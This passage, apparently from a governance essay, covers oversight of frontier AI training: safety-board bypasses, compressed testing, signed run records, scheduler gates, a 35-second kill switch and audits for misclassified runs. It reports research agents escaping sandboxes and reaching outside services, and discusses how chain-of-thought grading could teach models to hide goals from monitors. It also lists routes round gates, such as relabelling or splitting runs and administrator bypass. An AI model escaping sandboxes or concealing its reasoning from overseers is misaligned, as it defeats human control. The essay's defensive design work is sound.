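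The Rogers Commission put more weight on pressure, concluding that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. When Thiokol came back with a recommendation to launch, based on much the same data, the NASA managers accepted it without a comparable challenge, which a purely rule-based explanation does not easily account for. Vaughan is still persuasive about the years before the teleconference, when nobody was hiding the damage and the waivers were official documents.

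If Vaughan is right, an AI developer cannot rely on finding rule-breakers. Suppose a monitor keeps flagging a model for probing its sandbox, and the team correctly records each attempt as harmless. By the tenth alert, the behaviour may seem a normal part of training, even though nobody has explained it. One remedy is to require a more senior approver each time the same requirement is waived again. Under that rule, NASA officials above Mulloy would have heard about the O-rings well before the sixth waiver.

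### A test in India without approval

Microsoft and OpenAI set up the processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. They agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one needed a review before its first release. The gate applied to release rather than training, but it is one of the few AI gates that have been the subject of a detailed public allegation of bypass.

In a 2024 New York Times report reprinted by the NZ Herald, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, alleged that Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed that it contained GPT-4, which was then unreleased. Kokotajlo said he was told that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval. He said the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop a wider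 release.

Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw replied that the tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said a predecessor to the board had reviewed and approved the first release based on GPT-4, in early 2023. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that this was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article and that Microsoft denied it.

Later reporting supports Kokotajlo. A 2025 article in The Atlantic, quoted in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, reported that OpenAI's directors had discovered a breach of the safety board's protocols. In April 2026, The New Yorker described how one director, Tasha McCauley, learned of it. According to the passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, an employee took her aside as she left a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned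 it in many hours of briefings.

Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* adds that OpenAI had advised against the test, and that Microsoft confirmed testing GPT-4 in India after The New Yorker's investigation. That confirmation would settle the main dispute, but Madhyamam reports it second-hand.

If these accounts are correct, nobody had to relabel anything, because Microsoft had the model and ran the search engine and so could start the test without asking. The safety board could still have refused, but only by demanding that Microsoft withdraw a model that already had users. The directors could not question the breach because nobody had told them about it.

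OpenAI has since made its oversight somewhat more independent. Altman left the board's safety committee in 2024, and the committee's chairman, Zico Kolter, sits on the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI but not on the company's board, as Fortune (2025) reported. Kolter is allowed to attend all of the company's board meetings and see the information that board receives about AI safety decisions. That access is perhaps as important as his seat, given how McCauley learned about India.

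### Too little time to refuse

A deadline can take away a reviewer's authority even if nobody overrules them. OpenAI gave its staff nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch in May 2024, according to unnamed sources cited by Fortune (2024). The company told the Washington Post that year that it had not cut corners, though it recognised the launch had been stressful for its teams. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* relays a Financial Times report that testers sometimes had less than a week for later models, compared with six months for GPT-4.

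Testing did not necessarily get worse in proportion when the time for it fell from six months to nine days, because a developer can reuse earlier tests and automate many of them. A short review becomes a problem when a test gives a surprising result. If the follow-up experiment takes two weeks and the launch is in nine days, the reviewers must either drop the experiment or ask executives to move a date that customers may already know. Reviewers therefore need the right to extend a review, and the review period should start only when they have the complete file.

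David Robinson made a broader complaint about pace when he left OpenAI in the autumn of 2026. He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he criticised the company's reliance on "iterative deployment", which means releasing a system and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he blamed the culture rather than a missing rule.

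Robinson wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants and busy airports, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that he also wanted companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields. Before anyone builds significantly more capable systems, he argued, researchers need new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching.

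OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary. The pauses of August and September are evidence for this, but they followed incidents, which is the pattern Robinson objected to. The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra supports the company better, because OpenAI acted on its own tests before the public had the model. Outsiders can hardly test Robinson's charge, because it is about attitude and speed, but he knew the process unusually well and his account agrees with the earlier reports about testing time.

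### Comparing the arrangements

A developer has to decide who classifies a run and, separately, who approves it.

| Arrangement | What it catches | What it tends to miss | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project team classifies | Technical details that only the team knows | Mistakes in the team's own favour | Minutes |
| A separate office classifies | Convenient labels, and similar runs that teams label differently | Differences that the team doesn't mention | Hours or days |
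| One person approves | Dangers that this person understands | Anything this person overlooks or would rather not see | As long as one busy person takes |
| Several people approve, each with a veto | Dangers that any one of them recognises | Anything missing from the file they all read | As long as the slowest takes, and more after a refusal |

For classification, the first two arrangements work best together. The team proposes a category and gives its reasons, and the office confirms or changes it. The office has to be separate from the team in practice, not just on paper. For example, the person who accepted Boeing's description of MCAS on the FAA's behalf worked for Boeing.

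The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended a strong version of such an office for NASA. An independent engineering authority would decide what counted as an anomaly, and only it could waive technical requirements. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. Mulloy could not have waived his own constraint under this arrangement.

Giving several reviewers a veto stops more dangerous runs than relying on one approver, but it also blocks more harmless ones. If each reviewer recognises a dangerous run 60% of the time and wrongly refuses a harmless one 5% of the time, three reviewers who judge independently and can each veto a run would stop about 94% of dangerous runs (1 − 0.4³) and refuse about 14% of harmless ones (1 − 0.95³).

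| Rule | Dangerous runs stopped | Harmless runs refused |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 60% | 5% |
| Three approvers, and two must refuse | 65% | 0.7% |
| Three approvers, and any one can refuse | 94% | 14% |

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz analysed this trade-off in 1986 and found that organisations that need everyone's consent accept fewer bad projects but also reject more good ones. Rejecting some good frontier runs seems reasonable, because a team can usually correct the fault and apply again, whereas the harm from a dangerous run may be permanent. But refusing one harmless run in seven would be intolerable across thousands of small experiments.

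The 94% figure depends heavily on the reviewers' independence. If all three read the same summary and it omits a troubling test result, they will probably all miss the same danger and provide little more protection than one approver would. Each may also read less carefully because two others are checking. OpenAI's three named approvers would catch more together if one studied the safety case, another looked at the raw logs and the third talked to the engineers privately.

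### Getting objections heard

Boisjoly and Thompson, engineers at a NASA contractor, did object, but they did so the night before a launch, when agreeing with them meant a public delay. A pre-mortem, in which a team imagines that its project has failed, brings out objections earlier. In the version popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein in 2007, everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure, and then they take turns reading out one reason each until the lists are finished. People can name a weakness without seeming disloyal, because everyone has been asked to.

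Experiments give this some support. In Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), people who did a pre-mortem on a plan for a flu epidemic lost more confidence in it than people who used other methods of criticism. Lower confidence isn't necessarily better judgement, and nobody has shown that pre-mortems prevent accidents. But they take little effort, and a team could also do one on the classification by imagining that an inquiry has found the run needed a full review, then asking why they thought it was exempt.

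People who dissent can put their jobs or money at risk. Thiokol moved McDonald to a lesser job after he testified about the teleconference, and restored him only after Congress protested. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to disparage the company and was prepared to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. OpenAI said it had never taken back vested shares, promised to drop the non-disparagement clause, and pointed to its anonymous hotline. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to give safety staff an anonymous way to report catastrophic dangers, and to send monthly updates to the person who reported.

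An anonymous report may still arrive too late to affect a run. A developer could therefore let any engineer on the project delay a run for a day by filing a written objection, which somebody outside the project must answer before the run starts. Misuse would cost little because the delay is short, though delaying a run on a very large cluster does cost some money.

NASA used recorded dissent in 2006, before the second shuttle flight after Columbia. The agency's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching because foam still posed a danger. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. Both signed the launch certificate with their objections written on it, and accepted the decision because the crew could shelter in the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew safely, which doesn't show who was right. But Griffin knew about the objections when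 he approved the launch, unlike the officials who approved the Challenger launch in 1986.

### The case against formal approval

The best evidence against heavy approval comes from ordinary software development. DORA, a research group at Google, surveys people who build and run software about how their teams work. Its 2019 report, by Forsgren, Smith, Humble and Frazelle, used answers from about 1,000 people to measure how often a team released changes, how long a finished change took to reach users, what share of changes failed, and how long the team needed to restore service.

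Some organisations required a senior manager or an outside body, such as a change advisory board, to approve significant changes. Respondents from these organisations were 2.6 times as likely to belong to the lowest-performing group, which typically took one to six months to put finished code into use. The researchers looked for a link between formal approval and a lower share of failed changes, and found no evidence of one. They recommended that colleagues review changes during development, with automated tests to catch faults early.

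One plausible reason for the result is that an outside board that sees dozens of changes a week can't understand most of them. Another is that teams expecting a long wait save up their changes and release them together, and a large release is harder to test and repair than a small one. Challenger fits part of this argument, since NASA had four levels of launch review and the upper ones did not know about the O-ring constraint.

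The survey has serious limits, though. Respondents chose whether to take part and described their own organisations. The data come from a single point in time, so they can't show whether approval slowed the teams or whether companies with old, fragile systems had added approval because changes kept failing. If many companies had done that, it could hide a real benefit of approval. The failure rate also counts a web page that loads badly the same as a lost customer database.

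The last point matters most for frontier training. If review halved the share of failed changes from 15% to 7.5%, a well-designed comparison would need about 275 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If review instead halved the risk of a disaster from 1 in 1,000 runs to 1 in 2,000, the comparison would need about 47,000 runs in each group. No developer will ever have that many frontier runs, so a survey like DORA's could find no benefit even if review prevented half of all disasters.

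Waiting for review is also less of a burden for a large training run than for a small change. A week is a long delay for a change that took an afternoon to write and that the team can reverse in minutes. It adds about 8% to a three-month run, and the reviewers can do much of their work while the team prepares the data. A developer has only a few such runs a year, so reviewers can study each one properly.

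DORA's result probably does carry over to small experiments in isolated environments, where mistakes are frequent, minor and reversible. Review by a colleague and automatic checks should be enough for most of them. In the same survey, people who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times as likely to be in the best-performing group, and this finding applies to runs of every size. A confusing process also gives a team with a deadline another reason to look for an exemption.

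The survey also gives developers reason to be suspicious of reviews that never change anything. Kokotajlo complained that OpenAI's early safety procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down. A developer can count how often its reviewers refuse a run, add a condition or ask for another test. If they have done none of these in a year, the teams may be very careful, or the reviewers may have no real power to refuse.

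## Linking approval to the computing cluster

Under most of the arrangements discussed so far, a person reads the reviewer's decision and then starts, delays or stops the run, so a refusal has no effect unless that person obeys it. A developer can instead configure the computing cluster not to run a large job without approval. Relabeling a job to avoid review is then much less effective, because software checks the job's contents and ignores its label on the form.

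A system that links approval to the computing cluster needs a signed record of each approved run, authorisation by two people, and a scheduler (the software that assigns jobs to processors) that refuses large jobs that have no such record. It also needs a way to stop a job that departs from its record.

### A rule that no software enforced

On 7 May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that graders in some of its RL training had seen the model's step-by-step reasoning, or chain of thought. This broke OpenAI's policy of keeping the chain of thought out of the reward so that models would not learn to hide their intentions from monitors.

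The affected models were GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and the mini models from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.4, according to the AI Advantage Team's *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, a summary for business readers. GPT-5.5 was not affected. OpenAI had already released the affected models when it disclosed the problem.

Redwood Research, a safety research group, saw a draft of OpenAI's account of accidentally grading its models' chains of thought during RL. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains how OpenAI found the mistake. OpenAI built an automatic detector for this kind of grading and used it to scan earlier training runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of its recorded attempts at tasks. OpenAI then corrected the reward calculations and expanded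 the detector. Anthropic had made a similar mistake on a larger scale, exposing the reasoning in 8% of RL episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI that the harm was probably small. Access to the reasoning had made no easily measured difference to the graders' scores, and OpenAI's measure of monitorability had stayed fairly constant during the affected training. The reviewer thought this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the mistake had caused him.

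The rest of his concern is hard to remove after the fact. Suppose a model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal, and neither of OpenAI's measurements would show it. The review puts these cases at 1.5 in 10,000 of all attempts, but multiplying the two percentages gives 1.5 in 100,000, which makes the scenario somewhat less worrying. OpenAI's staff considered it unlikely but could not share their reasons. A later model trained on an affected model's outputs can also acquire the fault, even if its own graders never see any reasoning.

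The rule was clear and unusually well suited to automatic enforcement, because software can detect whether the reasoning text reaches the program that calculates the reward. A check before launch would have let OpenAI hold each run until somebody corrected the grader. Because there was no such check, OpenAI had to investigate several released models and still could not rule out every effect.

### How Google checks software before it runs

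Google has long automatically enforced approvals for ordinary software. Google (2019) announced Binary Authorization for Borg, which checks software at deployment to reduce the risk that an employee misuses their access. Borg runs jobs on Google's clusters, which have up to tens of thousands of machines each. Lees and Chuvakin (2025) still describe Binary Authorization as how Google verifies where its code came from.

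Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes a process in which a code change is reviewed by at least one engineer other than the person who wrote it. A locked-down build system then turns the code into a program and issues a signed certificate listing the sources, the build settings and a cryptographic hash of the program. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file produces a different hash.

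When somebody submits the program as a job, Borg's central controller checks it against the policy for that service and refuses to start it if it does not comply, even if the person is otherwise authorised to start jobs. The settings supplied at launch go through the same review as the code, so an employee cannot run an approved program with unapproved options. Changing the policy also requires a review.

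Each job runs under an identity that gives it access to particular data, and the strictness of the check depends on that access. Google requires the full protection for identities with access to user data, but test jobs without that access can run with fewer controls. An AI developer could protect its frontier checkpoints similarly if its storage system released the weights only to jobs with an approved record. A team that described a large run as a small experiment could perhaps start the job, but the job couldn't load the frontier model's weights.

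In rare cases, a service on Google's system can opt out of the launch check with an adequate justification, and staff can override the check in an emergency. An override notifies a central security team and logs a snapshot of the code. Google Cloud also says that the iterative development of machine-learning code is poorly suited to human review before deployment, so the company relies on other controls for that code.

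Because AI researchers spend most of the day on iterative development, that last exception makes the precedent a poor fit for small experiments. It suits the few large frontier runs much better. Google also benefited because most of its teams already used the same systems to store, review, build and deploy code. A laboratory where every research group has its own launch scripts would have to standardise them first.

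### The signed run record

For a training run, the record has to describe more than a program. The table gives an illustrative minimum.

| Field | What the record contains | How the cluster can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Its architecture and number of parameters | Inspect the model that the job loads |
| Starting checkpoint | A hash of the weights | Calculate the hash again at launch |
| Data | Hashes of the files, and the names of any teacher models | Let the job read only those files |
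| RL environments | Versions of the tasks, the graders and any other models involved | Load them only from a store of approved versions |
| Tools | Every tool and network connection the model may use | Block everything else |
| Compute budget | The maximum FLOP and processor-hours | Count processor time while the job runs |

The record can include the team's name for the run, but the scheduler should not base its decision on that name. The entry for graders should list which parts of a model's output each grader receives, so that the launch check could enforce OpenAI's rule about the chain of thought.

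Two people sign the record with digital signatures, which show which key was used to sign the file and whether the file has changed since. The person leading the run signs to confirm that the record is complete, and an approver from outside the team signs to authorise the run. The scheduler should reject a record if both signatures come from the same person or the same team. A colleague with the same deadline is a poor choice of approver for a frontier run, so this rule is stricter than Google's, which lets a close colleague review an ordinary code change.

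Requiring two signatures protects against one person acting alone and against a thief with one stolen account. It doesn't help if both signers want to avoid the review, or if the second signs requests without checking them. AI agents that launch jobs must go through the same checks as the people they work for.

Researchers often need to adjust settings during a run. If the record fixed every setting, they would need two new signatures for each small correction, and the signers would soon stop reading the requests. The record can instead approve a range. For example, it might let the team vary the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights, between two stated values. A new tool or data source would still need a new approval.

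### The gate as an algorithm

The scheduler can apply the same short procedure to every training job above a small size limit:

1. **Identify the starting checkpoint.** Calculate the hash of the weights the job will load and look it up in the register of run lineage. If the job starts from scratch, set the earlier compute to zero. If the register does not contain the checkpoint, hold the job.
2. **Add up the compute.** Add the FLOP of all earlier runs in the lineage, counting each run once, and then add the maximum for the new job.
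3. **Compare the measured properties with the trigger.** These include the total compute, the model's tools and network access, and the latest capability scores of the starting checkpoint. If none of them meets the trigger, launch the job as exempt and record it.
4. **Match the configuration to the approval.** If the trigger applies, find the signed record and compare each of its fields with the job.
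5. **Launch, hold or escalate.** Launch the job if everything matches. Hold it if there is no valid record or if a field differs. Escalate it to the office that classifies runs if the software cannot measure a property or if two measurements conflict.

With C₁ to Cₖ as the compute of the earlier runs, C_new as the maximum for the new job and T as the compute threshold, the second and third steps amount to this test:

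C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₖ + C_new > T

In the earlier example, the model reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP over three runs, which would exceed a threshold of 10²⁶. After finishing pretraining and RL, the team submits the last job, labelled "fine-tune", without a signed record.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Identify the checkpoint | The hash matches the weights saved at the end of RL |
| Add up the compute | 6 × 10²⁵ + 3 × 10²⁵ + 2 × 10²⁵ = 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
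| Compare with the trigger | The total exceeds 10²⁶, so the job needs approval |
| Match to the approval | The scheduler finds no signed record for the job |
| Decide | Hold |

The label "fine-tune" has no effect on the result, and splitting the last job would not help the team either. Suppose the team first submits a job of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total comes to 9.8 × 10²⁵, which is still below the threshold, so the job correctly starts without review. When the team submits the remaining 1.2 × 10²⁵ from the new checkpoint, the total is again 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the scheduler holds the job.

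Once a model has passed the threshold, every later job in its lineage exceeds it too, including a two-hour run to correct a formatting error. Sending all of these jobs to senior leaders would waste their time. Reviewers can avoid this by approving a limited set of small follow-up runs when they approve the large one, and the scheduler can then match each small job to that approval.

The scheduler also needs a figure for the new job's compute that does not depend entirely on the team. Suppose the team reserves 20,000 processors for 29 days, and each can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations per second. Twenty-nine days is about 2.5 million seconds, so the ceiling is:

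20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 2.5 × 10⁶ = 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

In practice, the processors might run at 40% of their peak speed, which gives the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the example. Using the ceiling prevents a team from lowering its total by assuming poor efficiency, but it would hold many jobs that stay well below the threshold. A reasonable compromise is to launch the job based on the team's estimate, convert that estimate into processor-hours, and stop the job once it has used those hours.

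The register will sometimes lack an entry for a harmless checkpoint. For example, converting the weights to a different number format gives the file a new hash but barely changes the model. Conversion tools should therefore add the new file to the register automatically. When they don't, holding the job is still the right default, because an honest team can usually explain where the file came from in a few minutes.

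### Stopping a run after launch

A launch check does not cover what happens to a job after it starts. Google's system compares running jobs with the current policy at least once a day, but when it finds a mismatch, it only notifies the service's owners. That is too slow and too weak for a frontier RL run, in which a model may be using tools the whole time.

The September incident at OpenAI, in which a research agent reached an outside chatbot, shows that a run can continue long after an alert. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert about 12 minutes after the agent's request, and a human reviewer acknowledged it roughly three minutes later. But the run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI attributed the delay to confusion over whether the monitoring system should have stopped the job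 automatically.

Monitoring can warn a company well before a breach, but somebody has to act on the warning. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident with its expanded monitoring in place. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. A replay is an easier test than a new attack, because the engineers already know what happened and may have designed the monitors with it in mind.

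In November 2026, OpenAI announced a central system for stopping jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a service that connects every research workload in which a model generates output, including sampling during training and evaluation. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the steps. A job registers with Control Room, specifies an approved safety case and receives an identifier, which it attaches to each request for model output. Before answering a request, the inference engine, the software that runs the model, checks with Control Room whether the job is still authorised. If a person or a monitoring system has stopped the job, the engine rejects the request.

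The job's code can keep running, but it stops receiving output from the model within 35 seconds of the instruction to stop. The delay occurs because a cache stores recent authorisations to cope with the volume of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero. The 35 seconds do not include the time needed to notice a problem and decide to act, which was by far the longest part of the September incident.

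*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that OpenAI put the check in the inference engines because researchers write and change their own job code all the time. The engines have fewer and more uniform code paths, so there are fewer places where a bug or a local change could remove the protection. If Control Room itself fails, the engines deny all requests. Google's emergency override, by contrast, also lets staff deploy software when the check is broken. Both choices are sensible because an outage at Google immediately affects its users, whereas a training run can usually resume from its last checkpoint.

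Control Room is the closest public example in AI research of an approval that machines check, but it lacks some of what a training gate needs. Cutting off a model's output halts an RL run, but pretraining and fine-tuning on fixed text don't depend on that output, so the scheduler has to control those jobs directly. The steps that ETV Bharat lists also do not include comparing a job's configuration with the safety case it cites. Without that comparison, a job could run under a safety case written for quite different work, which the signed run record is meant to prevent.

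A developer has to decide which departures from the approved plan should stop a run automatically. A new tool, an unlisted data source, an unapproved network connection or an exhausted compute budget are good candidates, because software can detect each fairly reliably. The job should save a checkpoint before it stops, so that a false alarm sets the run back by hours rather than weeks. After a hardware fault, the run can restart under the same approval record if the checkpoint it loads has the same hash as the last one saved.

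An approval can also become unsound when the job has not changed. According to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, OpenAI's September guidelines call for a plan to pause all affected training runs if somebody discovers a problem, such as a new security flaw, that might invalidate the runs' safety case. Signed records would make pausing much quicker, because staff could search for every run that uses a faulty sandbox and withdraw those approvals together.

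### Administrators, small jobs and data

Cluster administrators can usually change the software that enforces the gate. They might install an inference engine without the authorisation check, or add an exception to the scheduler for a colleague in a hurry. Google restricts access to the systems that enforce Binary Authorization with automated and manual controls. OpenAI runs continuous checks for engines that bypass or disable Control Room, but CIOL notes that the company has not published an independent assessment showing that it has closed every such route. At a minimum, changing the gate's code should require approval from someone outside the infrastructure team, and the logs should go to storage that administrators cannot edit.

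The gate also controls only the machines connected to it. If a team can rent processors from an outside cloud company and copy a checkpoint there, the job will bypass the internal scheduler. Restricting access to the weights helps with this too, because a rented cluster is of little use for training a frontier model whose weights cannot leave the company's storage. An auditor might find any remaining outside runs by comparing spending with approved runs.

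Tracking small jobs takes a lot of staff time, mainly to sort out errors. If researchers launch 5,000 small jobs a month and the gate wrongly holds 2% of them, someone has to clear 100 jobs, and the researchers will press for a higher size limit. A developer can reduce the work by letting jobs below the limit run freely on small models while refusing to start a large run from any unregistered checkpoint. Researchers then have a reason to register the few results they want to keep, and no one has to track the rest.

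This still does not cover data that a small job generates for a later, large run. The large run's record should list that data and the model that produced it.

Changes in data are hard to measure even when the records are complete. A hash shows that a file has changed but not whether the change matters, so correcting one spelling mistake looks the same as replacing half the documents. Software can count how many documents differ between the two versions, but that number is a weak guide to the effect, as the GPT-4.1 experiments with insecure code showed. In RL, the model learns from text it generates during training, so nobody can hash that text beforehand. Reviewers can approve the tasks and the graders, but they have to monitor the run to see what the model does with them.

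A run can match its approved configuration and still be unsafe. In the September incident, the agent got out through a gap in the network restrictions, so a record stating that the model had no internet access could have matched the intended set-up in every field. Redwood Research warns against focusing too much on hiding the chain of thought from graders, because rewarding a model's final answers can also change how it reasons. A run could therefore pass a check that graders can't see the chain of thought and still produce a model whose reasoning is less useful to the people monitoring it.

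## Audits that look for misclassified runs

The scheduler described above would start most jobs as exempt, and nobody would look at them again unless something went wrong. An auditor who reads only the files of reviewed runs can judge the reviewers' work but will miss misclassified runs, because they have no review files. Auditors therefore have to take much of their sample from the exempt jobs.

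### Sampling exempt work

The NRC checks whether reactor owners have misclassified changes to their plants. Its inspectors periodically examine a sample of the changes that owners made under 10 CFR 50.59 without asking for approval, including changes that owners screened out and never fully evaluated. Inspectors who read only the full evaluations would miss about 99% of the owners' decisions. If inspectors find that a change needed more review than it got, the NRC can cite the owner for a violation.

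Inspectors can check only a small sample. One unit produces about 1,400 screenings in three years, so an inspector who read 25 of them would cover less than 2%. An inspector can also pick the right change and still miss the problem. The 2009 inspection at San Onofre included the new steam generators, but its inexperienced inspector found nothing wrong.

The number of checks and the auditor's skill combine in a simple formula. Suppose a share q of exempt runs is misclassified, and an auditor who examines such a run recognises the mistake with probability s. Each random check then finds a misclassified run with probability qs, and the probability that n checks find at least one is:

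1 − (1 − qs)ⁿ

If 2% of exempt runs are misclassified, the formula gives these results:

| Runs checked | Auditor recognises every wrong label (s = 1) | Auditor recognises half of them (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 39% |
| 150 | 95% | 78% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 95% |

An auditor who misses half the wrong labels has to do about twice as many checks for the same result. At two hours each, 300 checks would take one person 15 working weeks.

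A clean audit of 50 runs is weak evidence that exempt runs are classified correctly. If nearly 6% of them were misclassified, a sample of 50 would contain no misclassified runs about one time in twenty, and even a perfect auditor would then find nothing. For a developer with 5,000 small jobs a month, that rate could mean almost 300 misclassified jobs.

An audit that will probably find at least one wrong label may still be unlikely to find a particular mislabeled run. If a team relabels one large run among 5,000 exempt jobs, 50 random checks have a 1% chance of including it. Auditors can improve on this by concentrating on the jobs that could do the most harm. Suppose only 200 of the 5,000 started from a frontier checkpoint or gave the model network tools. If 40 of the 50 checks go to those jobs, each of them has a 20% chance of being checked. The other ten checks should stay random, because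 the auditors may be wrong about which jobs are dangerous.

To estimate how often auditors catch misclassified runs, a developer can add deliberately mislabelled records to the sample without telling the auditors which they are. Auditors will probably catch more if they classify each job from its technical records before seeing its label.

AI agents can read far more logs than people can, which raises n, but they may lower s. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and delegated much of their analysis to agents. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

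### Accounting for all the compute

A sample drawn from the register of runs can't include a run that nobody registered. Boeing's inspectors could have checked every open removal record in the factory without learning that the door plug had been removed, because nobody had created a record for it. Auditors should therefore also choose a checkpoint from storage or a job from the scheduler's log and ask for its entry in the register.

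They can do the same for the whole cluster by comparing the available processor time with the time that registered work accounts for. The invented figures below are for a cluster of 100,000 processors over 30 days.

| Use | Processor-hours |
|---|---|
| Approved training runs | 38 million |
| Registered exempt runs | 14 million |
| Running models for staff and customers | 11 million |
| Idle time and repairs | 7 million |
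| Unexplained | 2 million |
| Total | 72 million |

The two million unexplained processor-hours are less than 3% of the total, but at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second they amount to about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is nearly 5% of the compute used to pretrain a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a larger share than DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL took. The gap could therefore hide an RL run that substantially changes a frontier model.

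Most gaps will have mundane explanations, such as crashed jobs that were logged incorrectly. Auditors need to keep tracing them until the hours still unexplained add up to less than the smallest run they would worry about. They should also look closely at the 11 million hours spent running models, because a cluster could easily record time spent generating answers during RL as ordinary use.

Reconciliation finds missing runs but not mislabelled ones. A run wrongly labelled as exempt is still counted among the 14 million exempt hours, so the totals match. The signed run records described earlier would help detect both problems, since they give the auditor something to compare with the log.

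### When relabelling pays

A team that considers relabelling a run can weigh what it would gain against what it might lose. In the simplest economic model of deterrence, which goes back to Gary Becker's work on crime in 1968, breaking the rule pays when:

B > p × F

Here B is the benefit, F is the penalty, and p is the chance that auditors catch this particular run, which is the share of comparable runs they examine multiplied by s.

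Suppose relabelling a run saves a team ten days, and auditors recognise half the wrong labels they see. If they examine 1% of comparable runs, the chance of catching a mislabelled run is 0.5%, and the penalty would have to be worth more than 2,000 days to deter the team. If they examine 20%, the chance rises to 10%, and the penalty would have to exceed 100 days. Deleting the weights of a three-month run would nearly be enough. If an automatic check covered every run and also recognised half the wrong labels, the penalty would only have to exceed 20 days.

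More checking is usually better than a harsher penalty. Daniel Nagin's 2013 review of research on criminal deterrence found that the certainty of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. A severe penalty also frightens people who have made an honest mistake, and the developer needs those people to come forward. Losing the weights is a fairly good penalty in this respect, because it takes away what the team gained without ruining anyone's career. A team that reports its own mistake could keep the weights if a late review finds the run safe.

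The formula applies only to people who know that they are choosing a false label. A team that has convinced itself that its run belongs in the lighter category doesn't expect a penalty, so raising the penalty will hardly change what the team does. Frequent audits can still help, because the team can learn from them where it went wrong.

### Runs just below the threshold

When a threshold brings extra scrutiny, people may arrange their work to stay under it, so an unusual number of cases falls just below the line. Economists call this bunching. *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (Palguta and Pertold, 2017) looks for it in Czech public procurement. A 2006 reform let officials choose which firms to invite to bid for contracts below certain values, such as 20 million koruna for construction work. Above those values, officials had to allow wider competition.

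Economists compared the distribution of estimated contract values before and after a reform introduced new thresholds. Once officials had a reason to stay under the thresholds, contracts piled up just below them, and those contracts were more likely to go to companies with anonymous owners. The earlier data are important because prices often cluster around round numbers for innocent reasons. A cluster that appears only after the rule is introduced was probably caused by the rule.

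To measure bunching, a researcher fits a smooth curve to the cases further from the threshold and uses it to predict how many should fall just below. If the curve predicts 20 cases and there are 40, a count of at least 40 would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. For a developer with a handful of large runs a year, the curve might predict two just below the threshold and an auditor might find four. That is also double the prediction, but a count of at least four would occur by chance about 14% of the time, so the auditor could conclude very little from it.

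The bunching test is more useful for the limit that separates small jobs from those needing approval, because a large developer may run thousands of small jobs a month. The developer could lower the limit and see whether the cluster of jobs just below it moves too. Even if it does, auditors can use the bunching only to decide where to sample. Some researchers will have shrunk their experiments to fit the limit, as it was meant to encourage, while others will have split a large run into pieces. Auditors should be able to distinguish the two by checking the run lineage.

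### Internal auditors

A company's internal audit department could do this sampling often and with little risk of exposing secrets. Internal auditors check whether a company's controls work, and they report to the board instead of to the managers they examine. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares the options for an AI developer.

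Audits can cover a model, the technical systems around it, or governance, which includes release gates and the controls on overriding them. A search for misclassified runs needs audits of both the technical systems and governance. Governance audits are cheap because they rely on documents and interviews, but they can miss what happens on the machines. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident-handling policies, yet it left known security flaws unpatched.

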